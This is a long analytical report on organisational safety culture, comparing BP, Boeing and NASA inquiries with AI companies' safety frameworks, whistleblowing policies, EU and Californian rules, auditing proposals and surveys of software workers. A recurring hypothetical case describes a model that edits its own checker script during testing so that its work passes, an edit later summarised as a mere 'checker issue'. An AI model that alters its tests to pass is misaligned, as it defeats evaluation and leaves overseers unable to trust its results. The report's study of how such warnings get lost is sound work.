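On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 170. *Impact of BP Baker Report* (Rodriguez, 2011) describes how an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined the safety culture of BP's American refineries. The panel visited refineries, surveyed staff and read documents. According to The Independent, it also interviewed more than 700 employees, from hourly workers to the chief executive.

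The panel distinguished personal safety (preventing injuries such as those from slips and falls) from process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions). BP had greatly reduced its injury rate. According to Izundu's report on the panel's findings in an oil industry journal, the company mistook this for evidence that its process safety was acceptable too.

Executives could easily make this mistake, because injuries happen often enough to count every month, while explosions are rare. A refinery with a 5 per cent chance of a major explosion each year has a 77 per cent chance of going five years without one, and its injury rate may fall throughout that time. Similarly, at the American nuclear plants described earlier, worker accidents were the only record with no significant link to the overall safety culture score.

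An AI company could make a similar mistake by counting its chatbot's offensive answers. Users complain about these every day, so the company can easily measure its progress. But a fall in complaints would be weak evidence about whether its models cheat on tests.

BP also had more direct signs of danger. Consultants working for the panel found overdue equipment tests and thinning pipes that the company had ignored, according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*. They also found that BP had failed to learn from near misses at all five of its American refineries. According to the US Department of Energy (2007), the panel concluded that BP had not given its employees a trusting and open environment. Staff may therefore have kept some warnings to themselves, but executives who measured process safety by the injury rate could have overlooked many warnings anyway.

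### Boeing 737 MAX: questions inside the company

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing had pointed regulators to the system's successful use on a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about.

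A committee of the US House of Representatives investigated the crashes and published its report in 2020. It found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design. In November 2016, the company's chief technical pilot told a colleague in a private message that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator. The FAA did not see this message until after both crashes. (A jury later acquitted the pilot of deceiving the regulator.)

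Some Boeing employees certify parts of its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Letting employees withhold approval offers little protection if they fear the manager who wants it.

In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the FAA reported that Boeing's senior managers and other staff had very different views of its safety culture. Employees doubted that the company's reporting channels would protect them from retaliation. The panel looked for the five parts of a safety culture that Reason had described and found Boeing's efforts to introduce them inadequate and confusing. Boeing had made retaliation harder by reorganising the unit that certifies aircraft, but managers could still punish its members through pay and layoffs.

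A month before the panel reported, the cover over an unused doorway had blown off a 737 MAX in flight. The NTSB concluded in 2025 that four bolts had been missing, and blamed Boeing for failing to adequately train, guide and oversee its factory workers. This failure differed from the one behind the crashes, so it does not show that employees had kept quiet about a known danger.

### Why lucky escapes get less attention

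Disasters create pressure for an inquiry, but after a near miss an organisation can often decide for itself how thoroughly to investigate. In 2024, Boeing's Starliner spacecraft had thruster trouble while carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA did not put the flight in its most serious class of mishap until February 2026. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said it should have done so from the start, and blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on schedule, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026).

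The mishap is now in the same class as the losses of Challenger and Columbia, although both astronauts survived (Michigan Public, 2026). Isaacman said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, not hardware. NASA might have learned this sooner if it had treated the mishap as seriously as a disaster from the beginning.

Investigators are even less likely to examine successful precautions. When managers delay a launch and nothing goes wrong, there may be no wreckage to study and no proof the delay was necessary. The managers who wanted to launch can still say the engineers worried too much.

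### Was the problem silence or the response?

All four disasters involved both failures to speak and failures to respond.

| Case | Where people kept quiet | Where the response failed |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Project managers did not tell senior officials about the engineers' objections | Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers |
| Columbia | Engineers stopped pressing for pictures | Managers cancelled the request without asking the engineers who needed it |
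| Texas City | Staff lacked a trusting and open environment | BP did not learn from near misses and relied on its injury rate |
| 737 MAX | A pilot's private message did not reach the regulator, and some certifying staff feared reporting pressure | Boeing kept a design that one of its engineers had questioned |

Thiokol's engineers went quiet after managers overruled them, and Rocha left his email unsent after NASA refused his request. Both cases fit the earlier argument that people stop speaking when they no longer expect anyone to act. Encouraging the engineers to speak would probably have helped less than requiring managers to answer them and to pass serious objections upwards.

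These cases mostly support Kroll and colleagues' view that people knew of the hazards beforehand. But they can't show what share of all accidents begin with an ignored warning, because writers choose cases like Challenger partly for their dramatic warnings.

### Limits of learning from disasters

Once investigators know what caused an accident, they can pick out the warnings that mattered from everything else people were worried about at the time. The Columbia board acknowledged this in its reply to the physicist Richard Feynman, who had served on the Challenger commission and compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The board said this comparison was possible only in hindsight. NASA's engineers expected many faults on every flight, and a flight with damaged O-rings was often followed by several without any, so each decision to continue looked reasonable when they made it.

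Studying only disasters causes another problem. Suppose engineers at each of two companies raise 200 serious warnings, ten of which concern a real danger. The careful company acts on 90 per cent of its warnings and the careless one on 10 per cent, and neither can tell in advance which warnings are real.

| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings acted on | 180 | 20 |
| Real dangers ignored | 1 | 9 |
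| False alarms ignored | 19 | 171 |
| Accidents, if every ignored danger causes one | 1 | 9 |
| Accidents with an ignored warning behind them | 100% | 100% |

An inquiry into any one of these accidents would find an ignored warning and might blame the company's culture. To tell the companies apart, investigators would also need to know how many warnings managers had acted on. The same caution applies to case reports from AI companies, since journalists are more likely to hear about a concern managers dismissed than one they quietly resolved.

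Investigators can also end up using "culture" as a label for whatever went wrong, unless they measure it separately from the accident. The Baker panel partly did so by surveying staff and examining all five refineries. Its findings also show that culture and disaster are only loosely connected, because BP had failed to learn from near misses at all five refineries, but only Texas City had the explosion that led to the inquiry.

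NASA's culture only partly explains the loss of the shuttle Columbia. In the summer of 2002, NASA grounded every shuttle because of technical problems found during maintenance, and the accident board thought NASA had handled them well. The same managers took foam strikes less seriously because years of safe landings had persuaded them that the foam was harmless. How an organisation classifies a particular hazard may therefore matter as much as its general willingness to listen.

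Despite these limits, inquiries can establish facts that surveys and accident statistics can't. A survey of Thiokol might have found, correctly, that its engineers felt able to object, but it would not have shown that Reinartz decided against passing on their objections. Investigators could establish that from testimony, and they could use logs to determine when the pictures of Columbia were cancelled.

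Thiokol's engineers saw the danger to Challenger and, the night before the launch, named the part that would fail. The accident therefore does not fit well with Perrow's idea that nobody can see some disasters coming. Columbia fits a little better, since hardly anyone at NASA thought before the launch that foam could destroy a shuttle. But after the foam hit the wing, engineers spent days asking for a closer look.

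## What AI companies promise, what laws require and how outsiders rate them

Investigators could read NASA's emails and question Thiokol's managers because fatal shuttle accidents had led to inquiries. Without a disaster, outsiders have to judge an AI company's culture mainly from its safety framework, its policy on raising concerns and its answers to questionnaires. European and Californian laws now require companies to provide more information about what happens internally, but most of it goes to regulators, directors or the person who raised the concern.

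### What twelve safety frameworks promise

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, as they had promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. On each criterion, a framework scored 0 per cent if it did not mention the practice and 100 per cent if it met the highest possible standard. The median overall score was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's 34 per cent. Any of the companies could score 54 per cent by adopting the best provision in the twelve frameworks for each criterion.

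The criteria come from Campos and colleagues, who divide culture into three parts: tone at the top, risk culture (their term for safety culture) and speak-up culture. Tone at the top is what senior leaders communicate about risk and safety. In a speak-up culture, employees can raise concerns without fear, anonymously if they prefer.

| Company | Tone at the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture |
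|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Eight of the twelve scored 10 per cent or lower on risk culture. The paper's text also gives eight for speak-up culture, but its table shows seven.

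A company could earn points for tone at the top by writing that it takes risk seriously. xAI got 50 per cent, partly for a sentence saying that it "seriously considers safety and security". For risk culture, the researchers looked for practices such as training and safety drills. NVIDIA scored highest because its framework describes regular drills and interviews in which engineers discuss early signs of risk. Anthropic got 50 per cent for compulsory training in information security, which has little to do with whether anyone listens to people who raise concerns.

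The speak-up scores were higher for companies that made more specific promises. Anthropic's framework let staff report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework. Anthropic also promised to protect staff who did so from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI scored only 25 per cent because its framework mentioned a policy for raising concerns but did not rule out retaliation.

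Culture barely affects the overall ratings. It makes up 10 per cent of the governance score, which is a quarter of the overall rating, and speak-up culture is a third of the culture score. A company that went from 0 to 100 per cent on speak-up culture would gain 0.8 percentage points overall.

Other governance criteria cover what happens to information after somebody reports it. OpenAI scored 90 per cent both for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test evidence and advises executives, and for a board committee that oversees the executives' decisions. On paper, OpenAI promised little about speaking up but had a good process for getting formal test results to executives and the board. Ruth's finding could have reached them through that process only if someone had put it in the report that the advisers read. OpenAI's executives can also decide without the group. Seven of the twelve companies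 scored zero for involving internal auditors, who might notice when a finding goes missing.

### What a framework score can't show

Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more or less than it publishes. For example, xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without the usual safety report. The researchers checked only whether a framework described a practice, so a company could score well for hiring auditors who lacked the skill or independence to find problems. They disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall.

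Some of the scores are already out of date. The researchers assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, but Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that December and replaced the original in February 2026. The new version dropped the company's promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, a change Anthropic explained at length. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and in places made them vaguer without a clear justification. Google DeepMind's earlier version named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions. The later one referred only to an "appropriate governance function", so an engineer with a warning would have to ask where to send it.

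OpenAI has since added its own document. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), an entry in a database of policy changes, records a small edit to that document in July 2026.

### A second set of ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, uses a wider range of evidence in its *AI Safety Index*. For the latest edition (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

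The index covers openness more fully than SaferAI's study does. Three of the four indicators in its governance category concern whistleblowing: whether a company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and the company's reporting culture and track record. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), from the index's previous edition, scored policies in detail on a scale from 0 to 10. The index and SaferAI's study rate some companies very differently.

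| Company | SaferAI: speak-up culture in the framework | Institute: policy quality, late 2025 | Institute: governance grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 4.7 | B |
| xAI | 75% | 1.0 | F |
| OpenAI | 25% | 4.8 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 4.9 (Google) | C- |
| Meta | 0% | 2.2 | D+ |

Google DeepMind got no points from SaferAI because its framework did not mention speaking up. But its parent company's code of conduct gives employees and the extended workforce several ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Google also gave the institute details of its investigation procedures and timeframes. xAI, by contrast, made a good promise in its framework but showed the institute little of the policy needed to carry it out.

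Meta's case shows that a good policy isn't enough. By 2026 the reviewers considered its policy reasonable, but thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A new employee who knew about this would have good reason to doubt the policy.

The index has weaknesses. Reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Some of their low marks may therefore result from not responding. The institute also gives companies credit for answering the survey and for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, though neither affects the governance grade.

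A short list of public complaints about a company, like a low count of incident reports, may mean that its staff are too frightened to criticise it.

### What the companies' reporting policies offer

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit, started a campaign to make AI companies publish their policies on raising concerns. In its launch text, *AI Companies*, AIWI asks each company to say whom it protects, what they can report, how it investigates and where else they can take their concerns. One unnamed company replied with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

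The campaign has had some success. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its whistleblowing policy. After Anthropic did so, AIWI counted four of six major companies that still had not published one. OpenAI, which already had a public policy, issued a new one in January 2026.

The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's published commitments. Anthropic's come mainly from its May 2025 framework. OpenAI's come from its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and an earlier announcement with the same title.

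| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Suspected breaches of the safety framework | Possible breaches of law or company policy, and serious health or safety risks to customers, society or OpenAI |
| Who receives reports | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Managers, human resources, compliance, legal or a 24-hour phone line |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| Retaliation | Promises to protect people who report | Does not tolerate it against people who report in good faith |
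| Route to the board | For reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct | The audit committee may hear of "certain issues" |

The first row matters most to someone like Ruth. A model editing its own checker script is alarming, but it doesn't mean anyone has broken the company's rules. She might reasonably have concluded from Anthropic's wording that the channel didn't cover her concern. OpenAI's wording is broader, though she would still have had to decide that a strange log was a serious safety risk.

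The policies also differ in whom they cover. In late 2025 the institute scored Anthropic 10 out of 10 and OpenAI 3 for the range of people protected, including contractors, suppliers and former employees. AIWI was less certain about Anthropic's coverage and, after reading the published policy, wanted to clarify how far it extends to research partners and the extended workforce. This gap matters because many of the people who test models and read their outputs work for contractors.

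Anthropic's framework guaranteed that a complaint would reach the board only if it was about one particular executive, and OpenAI's announcement says only that some issues "may" reach the audit committee. If the person who handles a report misjudges it, the directors may never hear of it. *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's survey of the companies, usefully asks whether investigators need management's approval before they open a case.

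Staff may not be able to enforce any of these promises. AIWI points out that an internal policy usually creates no legal rights in the United States, where most technology companies can dismiss people at will. It also cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure doesn't show that internal channels are more dangerous than external ones. If 95 of every 100 whistleblowers go to their employer first, and all 100 face the same risk, about 95 per cent of retaliation cases will involve people who reported internally.

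Enforceable rights have to come from law. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against bills that contained whistleblower protections, arguing that the bills could expose trade secrets.

### Seven signs of a healthy risk culture in the EU code

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Most of the large Western developers signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since 2 August 2026.

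The safety and security chapter includes a commitment on who is responsible for risk inside the company. Under one of its measures, numbered 8.3, signatories must promote a healthy risk culture. The measure gives seven examples of indicators:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
2. People can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
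3. Staff who assess risk have enough independence, and their incentives discourage excessive risk-taking.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the framework.
5. Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on what they report.
6. The company reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find.
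7. The company doesn't retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they have good reason to believe.

This is the closest any AI rule comes to requiring a transparency culture. It includes all three of Campos and colleagues' parts of culture. The fourth and fifth indicators go further, because they require a company to ask its staff and look at what happened to their reports, not just produce a well-written document.

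But the seven indicators are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a company may choose which to use. The code sets no pass mark for the survey and does not define "actively" or "appropriately". No indicator covers the step at which Ruth's company failed, where a report loses detail as it passes from one manager to the next, so a company could do well on all seven even if warnings don't reach its executives.

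The results are also hard for outsiders to see. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and updates to it, while the public gets at most a summary. The code doesn't require a company to publish its survey results or its number of reports.

### The right to report in Europe and California

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has given rights to individuals who report breaches of the AI Act. An employer with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of acknowledging it, tell the person what it has done. Staff can also go straight to the authorities, and the AI Office has had an anonymous online channel since November 2025. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as staff. An employer that punishes someone who made a report must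 prove that it had another reason.

The directive protects people who report breaches of law, but a risk may not break any law. An engineer who believed that her company was hiding a model's dangerous ability from the AI Office would probably qualify, but one who had found an odd log file might not. Each member state also decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is more specific about what happens inside an AI company. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must give certain employees a way to report anonymously, send the reporting employee monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least every three months. They don't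 have to share a report with a director it accuses.

The quarterly rule is the most useful part of SB 53 for internal transparency because it lets reports bypass managers who might filter them. For reports that qualify, it cuts the number of levels below the chief executive, which Reason asked about, to almost zero.

However, few reports will qualify. The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must believe that the company has broken the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Ruth was testing programming ability, so she may not be a covered employee, and one edited script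 falls far below the threshold for catastrophic risk.

| Rule | What someone could measure | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, risk culture measure | Survey answers, use of reporting channels, share of reports acted on | The company, and the AI Office if it asks |
| EU whistleblower directive | Days until acknowledgement and until feedback | The person who reported, and a court or authority in a dispute |
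| SB 53, internal channel | Monthly updates and quarterly reports | The person who reported, and officers and directors |
| SB 53, reports to the state | Reports from employees that the attorney general has reviewed | The public, in an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |

Large developers must also publish a safety framework under SB 53, and Stelling and colleagues note that breaking it can cost up to $1 million per violation. It is still unclear what would count as a violation. The penalty gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them. A company whose framework doesn't mention speaking up scores zero with SaferAI, but it has made no promise about speaking up that it could be penalised for breaking.

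Employers seem to be taking the legal risk seriously. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Debevoise, predicts more internal complaints about AI and lists retaliation claims under state law among the dangers of handling them badly.

### How an auditor could go beyond documents

Neither set of ratings involved watching people at work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that existing checks on AI companies extend beyond models and security to how the organisation makes decisions. It proposes that companies employ auditors who report directly to the board, as banks do. The EU code already requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking that their risk management works and for reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body.

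They sort an auditor's evidence into four kinds, and what an auditor would find at Ruth's company depends on which kinds the auditor can see. Structural information, such as policies and organisation charts, would show that the company has a hotline. Procedural information, such as internal reports, would include the green slide. An auditor who saw only these two kinds would find nothing wrong. Operational information includes records of incidents and interviews with staff, in which Ruth could explain what she saw. Technical information includes the log, which would prove that she was right.

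The auditor would also have to choose how often to repeat the audit. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of governance to stay accurate for longer than audits of models, because decision-making structures change slowly. That may be true of committees and job titles, but it seems optimistic for culture. In the injury research described earlier, safety surveys became less accurate predictors over longer periods, and AI companies change faster than factories. Major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss the preparations for two or three of them.

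*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar work by outside auditors, who would see confidential records of how a company makes safety decisions and interview its staff. They would thoroughly assess slow-moving matters such as safety culture at intervals, and a new release or serious incident would prompt an extra review. This timetable suits culture better than a yearly visit, since people's willingness to object matters most just before a release.

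The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, the near-term goal for the leading developers, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to reach the top two levels.

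Auditors with inside access have divided loyalties, because internal auditors work for the company they are checking and outside auditors are usually paid by it. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and requiring a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and the industry. They also worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. This danger seems especially great in audits of culture, because a company can coach its staff for an interview more easily than it can change a model's test results.

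### Testing one EU indicator at Ruth's company

Suppose Ruth's company has signed the EU code and wants to show that it meets the fifth indicator, on using reporting channels and acting on reports. It tells the AI Office that staff filed 36 reports about model risk last year and that it has closed 34 of them. These figures don't show that the company acted on the reports, because it could have closed them without reading them.

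An auditor starts with the 34 closed reports. Six led to a change in a test or a release. In 16 cases, managers told the person who reported why they would not act. The other 12 were closed automatically after 30 days without a reply. So 22 of the 36 reports, or 61 per cent, got a real answer. The auditor then gives the 16 rejections to an engineer from another team, who agrees with 13 of them, which is reasonable evidence that managers read the reports they answer.

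Next, she checks who filed the reports. The information security team filed 27 of the 36, and the team that tests models before release, where Ruth works, filed one.

That team may have had nothing to report, so the auditor runs the log check described earlier on 40 serious anomalies. Staff had mentioned 30 of them to a colleague or manager, usually in a quick message like Ruth's, but had entered only one in the reporting system. Ten of the 40 had reached somebody who could delay a release. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 14 to 40 per cent, which is low even at the top of the range.

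Staff at the company therefore do speak up, but they don't use the reporting channel for the findings that matter most. The indicator's wording covers only the channel, so an official who followed it literally wouldn't learn about the 29 anomalies that staff raised in other ways. Better evidence would combine the share of reports that got a reasoned answer, a breakdown by team, an independent opinion on the rejections and a random sample from the logs. The company could produce all of this in a few weeks. The AI Office would still have to decide whether a figure such as 61 per cent is good enough, because the code sets no pass mark.

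## What AI and software workers say about raising concerns

The auditor at Ruth's company could tell from the logs and messages that staff had mentioned 30 anomalies to somebody but entered only one in the reporting system. She would have to ask them why. Researchers have asked similar questions of thousands of software workers and a few hundred people who had ethical concerns about software or AI. Very few published answers seem to come from staff at frontier AI companies.

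### Six statements about a software team

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, measures how close a team comes to Westrum's generative culture, in which information reaches whoever needs it. In its questionnaire, people rate six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the average is the culture score. One statement is that nobody punishes people who bring bad news. Others are about whether people on the team look for information and treat failures as chances to improve the system.

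All six statements are favourable, so someone who agrees with everything gets a perfect score. Five of them begin "On my team". DORA warns companies against looking only at the culture of local teams, but Ruth's company would be doing that if it relied on these questions, and she could honestly give her own team high marks.

DORA finds that a higher culture score predicts better software delivery and organisational performance. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023* put organisational performance 30 per cent higher where teams had generative cultures. But the same people rate both the culture and the results, so the link may partly reflect their mood.

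DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025 and collected more than 100 hours of interviews and other qualitative data. Its main findings are about AI tools, which 95 per cent of respondents used. Greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery, but also with more releases that needed urgent repair. DORA's head, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the gains were "not a huge improvement".

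Circei (2026) reports in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* that DORA has dropped its 2026 survey and is moving towards interviews and observation, partly because a yearly survey is too slow. Alex Circei runs a company that sells software measurement, so he has a commercial interest in what replaces the survey. Observation might reveal more about openness than the survey's six statements do, but companies will lose a yearly comparison with thousands of others.

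### Why fast delivery isn't safety

Westrum's model was originally a way to predict safety. IT Revolution's *Westrum's Organizational Model in Tech Orgs* argues for extending it to software, because in health care safety is a form of performance. However, good performance in delivering software doesn't have to include safety.

DORA measures throughput (how quickly and how often changes reach users) and instability (how often those changes need urgent repair). The instability measure includes outages and bugs that people notice straight away, but not harm that nobody has noticed.

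Suppose a company releases 100 changes in a month and has to withdraw five because they break something. Its failure rate is 5 per cent. Three of the other changes contain a hidden danger, such as a model that edits its own tests, but they count as successes. If staff become more open and their warnings lead engineers to withdraw two of those three, the failure rate rises to 7 per cent even though the company is safer. Delivery would also have looked slower if Ruth's executive had held the release for a day to read her log.

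### Reviewing failures without blame

DORA recommends that teams hold a blameless postmortem after a failure, a practice that Google helped to popularise. At Google, engineers write one after a serious incident such as a long outage or a loss of data:

1. They record what happened, whom it affected and how people fixed it.
2. They look for causes in the software, tools and procedures, and assume that everyone acted sensibly on what they knew at the time.
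3. They list changes that would prevent a repeat and make someone responsible for each.
4. Colleagues check the document and share it so that other teams can learn from it.

In a review of this kind at Ruth's company, engineers would ask why the test setup allowed a model to change the checker script, and why the edit was reported as a "checker issue" in the weekly summary. They would spend little time on who left the script open to editing.

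DORA argues that removing blame removes fear, so people bring up problems sooner. This conflicts a little with Reason's just culture, which keeps sanctions for reckless acts. In Westrum's scheme, a bureaucratic organisation responds to failure with justice and a generative one with inquiry. A company can do both by investigating deliberate rule-breaking separately and using the review only to work out what went wrong.

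DORA gives no figures for the effect of blameless reviews. It cites a two-year Google study which found that high-performing teams need trust and psychological safety, but that finding doesn't show that blameless reviews create either. Teams that review their failures carefully probably have other good habits too. A large company could separate the effect of the reviews from those habits by introducing reviews in randomly chosen teams first, then comparing how often the same fault recurs in those teams and in the rest.

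A review also starts only after somebody recognises a failure. Ruth's lead had already decided there wasn't one, so her company would probably not have held a review. The company would need to review selected near misses as well as outages.

### Most people speak, but fewer see results

*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful recent survey of people who build software, and it covers ethical concerns of every kind. The researchers questioned 217 software practitioners recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. They excluded anyone who failed questions checking their attention and basic technical knowledge. Respondents came from more than 100 companies, and 123 respondents said their employer's software raised ethical issues. Privacy was the most common concern.

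The researchers asked these 123 people what happened next, though a few skipped some of the questions.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did they feel that their opinions on ethical issues were valued? | 61% did |
| Could they intervene when they noticed an issue? | 25% rarely or never |
| Did they give their views to more senior colleagues? | 19% rarely or never |
| Did doing so influence the final product? | 27% rarely or never |

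Most of them had therefore told someone more senior, which fits what the auditor found at Ruth's company. People who gave their views more often also tended to say that those views influenced the product (a correlation of 0.59). This could be because people speak up when they think someone will act. But speaking more often may also bring more results, and people who like their employer may answer both questions favourably.

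Olson and colleagues report that 82 per cent of respondents were comfortable sharing information about ethical issues with the researchers in an anonymous survey. This figure does not measure how comfortable they would be telling their manager.

Pressure to release also seems to interfere with how teams deal with ethical issues. Of the 22 people whose companies put release deadlines first, 14 said it did. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with Ruth's nine days.

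Women and Black respondents were more likely to feel that their opinions counted. However, the two largest groups in the sample were white men from richer countries (62 people) and Black women from poorer ones (61 people), so the survey can't show whether the difference comes from gender, race, country or the kind of company that hires in each place.

In an earlier study, *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues let participants decide what counted as an ethical concern. As Olson and colleagues describe it, the concerns included military uses, surveillance and manipulative advertising. Dealing with them often depended on individual initiative, and people with little financial security were less able to take the risk. An engineer who objects to what a product is for probably faces more resistance than one who finds a fault in it, since managers can fix a fault and still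 sell the product. Ruth's company lost her finding even though it concerned a fault rather than the product's purpose.

### Ethics staff who couldn't stop a launch

Some companies employ people whose job is to raise concerns. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Many of those who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers, and four of the 25 refused to be recorded. The interviews may therefore leave out the people with the most to lose by talking.

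Those who did talk said colleagues were mostly friendly and willing to help. They struggled because product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders judged teams by launches and by measures such as revenue or user numbers. Product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious objection would delay the launch. One former employee said it was risky to call loudly for a product to slow down.

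The ethics staff had to rely on persuasion. One staff member rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. An intern's job was to find evidence that a company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by limiting it, and he never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. Each reorganisation could break the personal relationships that the ethics staff depended on.

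Another man left his company because he expected to be the one who discovered a problem just before or after a launch. He thought he would then have to become a whistleblower, without any protection. In terms of the earlier sum, he stood to lose a lot by speaking up in his job (a high c), and his lack of authority made action unlikely (a low a).

For comparison, the interviewer also spoke to a director who didn't work on ethics. He said his company was well managed and that ethical problems rarely surfaced. Academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been protecting his employer, or he may not have heard of any problems, since he had never consulted the company's fairness team.

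Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80 per cent of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that nobody carried out. Anyone who makes dozens of recommendations will probably see at least one ignored, so the share of recommendations that companies carry out would be more informative.

### Details that never reached the safety team

Engineers can also talk freely among themselves but leave out the people who look for hazards. In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) asked how teams that build AI systems think about what might go wrong. They approached 37 people, mainly through personal connections, and eight agreed to talk for half an hour. Two of them wanted to see the questions beforehand to make sure they had approval to answer.

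A systems engineer complained that other engineers might not share all the details with a safety team because they thought its members weren't "technical enough". Another worker said that discussions of hazards usually excluded a designer on the team because he didn't have "AI" in his job title. These single accounts show that such things can happen, but not how often. If this kind of exclusion is common, a survey of psychological safety could miss it, since the engineers who withhold details may themselves feel safe speaking up.

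Interviewees also said that some organisations had avoided analysing hazards because knowing about a danger could make them legally responsible for it. One company instead encouraged warnings by letting employees submit a paper about a possible failure and paying them a bonus if that failure later occurred. If that was the whole rule, an employee whose warning led the company to prevent the failure would earn nothing, while one whose warning was ignored might be paid. A better scheme would reward warnings that lead to a useful change.

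All these interviews are at least three years old and took place before AI agents wrote much of the code at leading companies. The pressure to launch has hardly eased since then, but the hazards and the people who look for them have changed.

### Comfort with AI tools is a different matter

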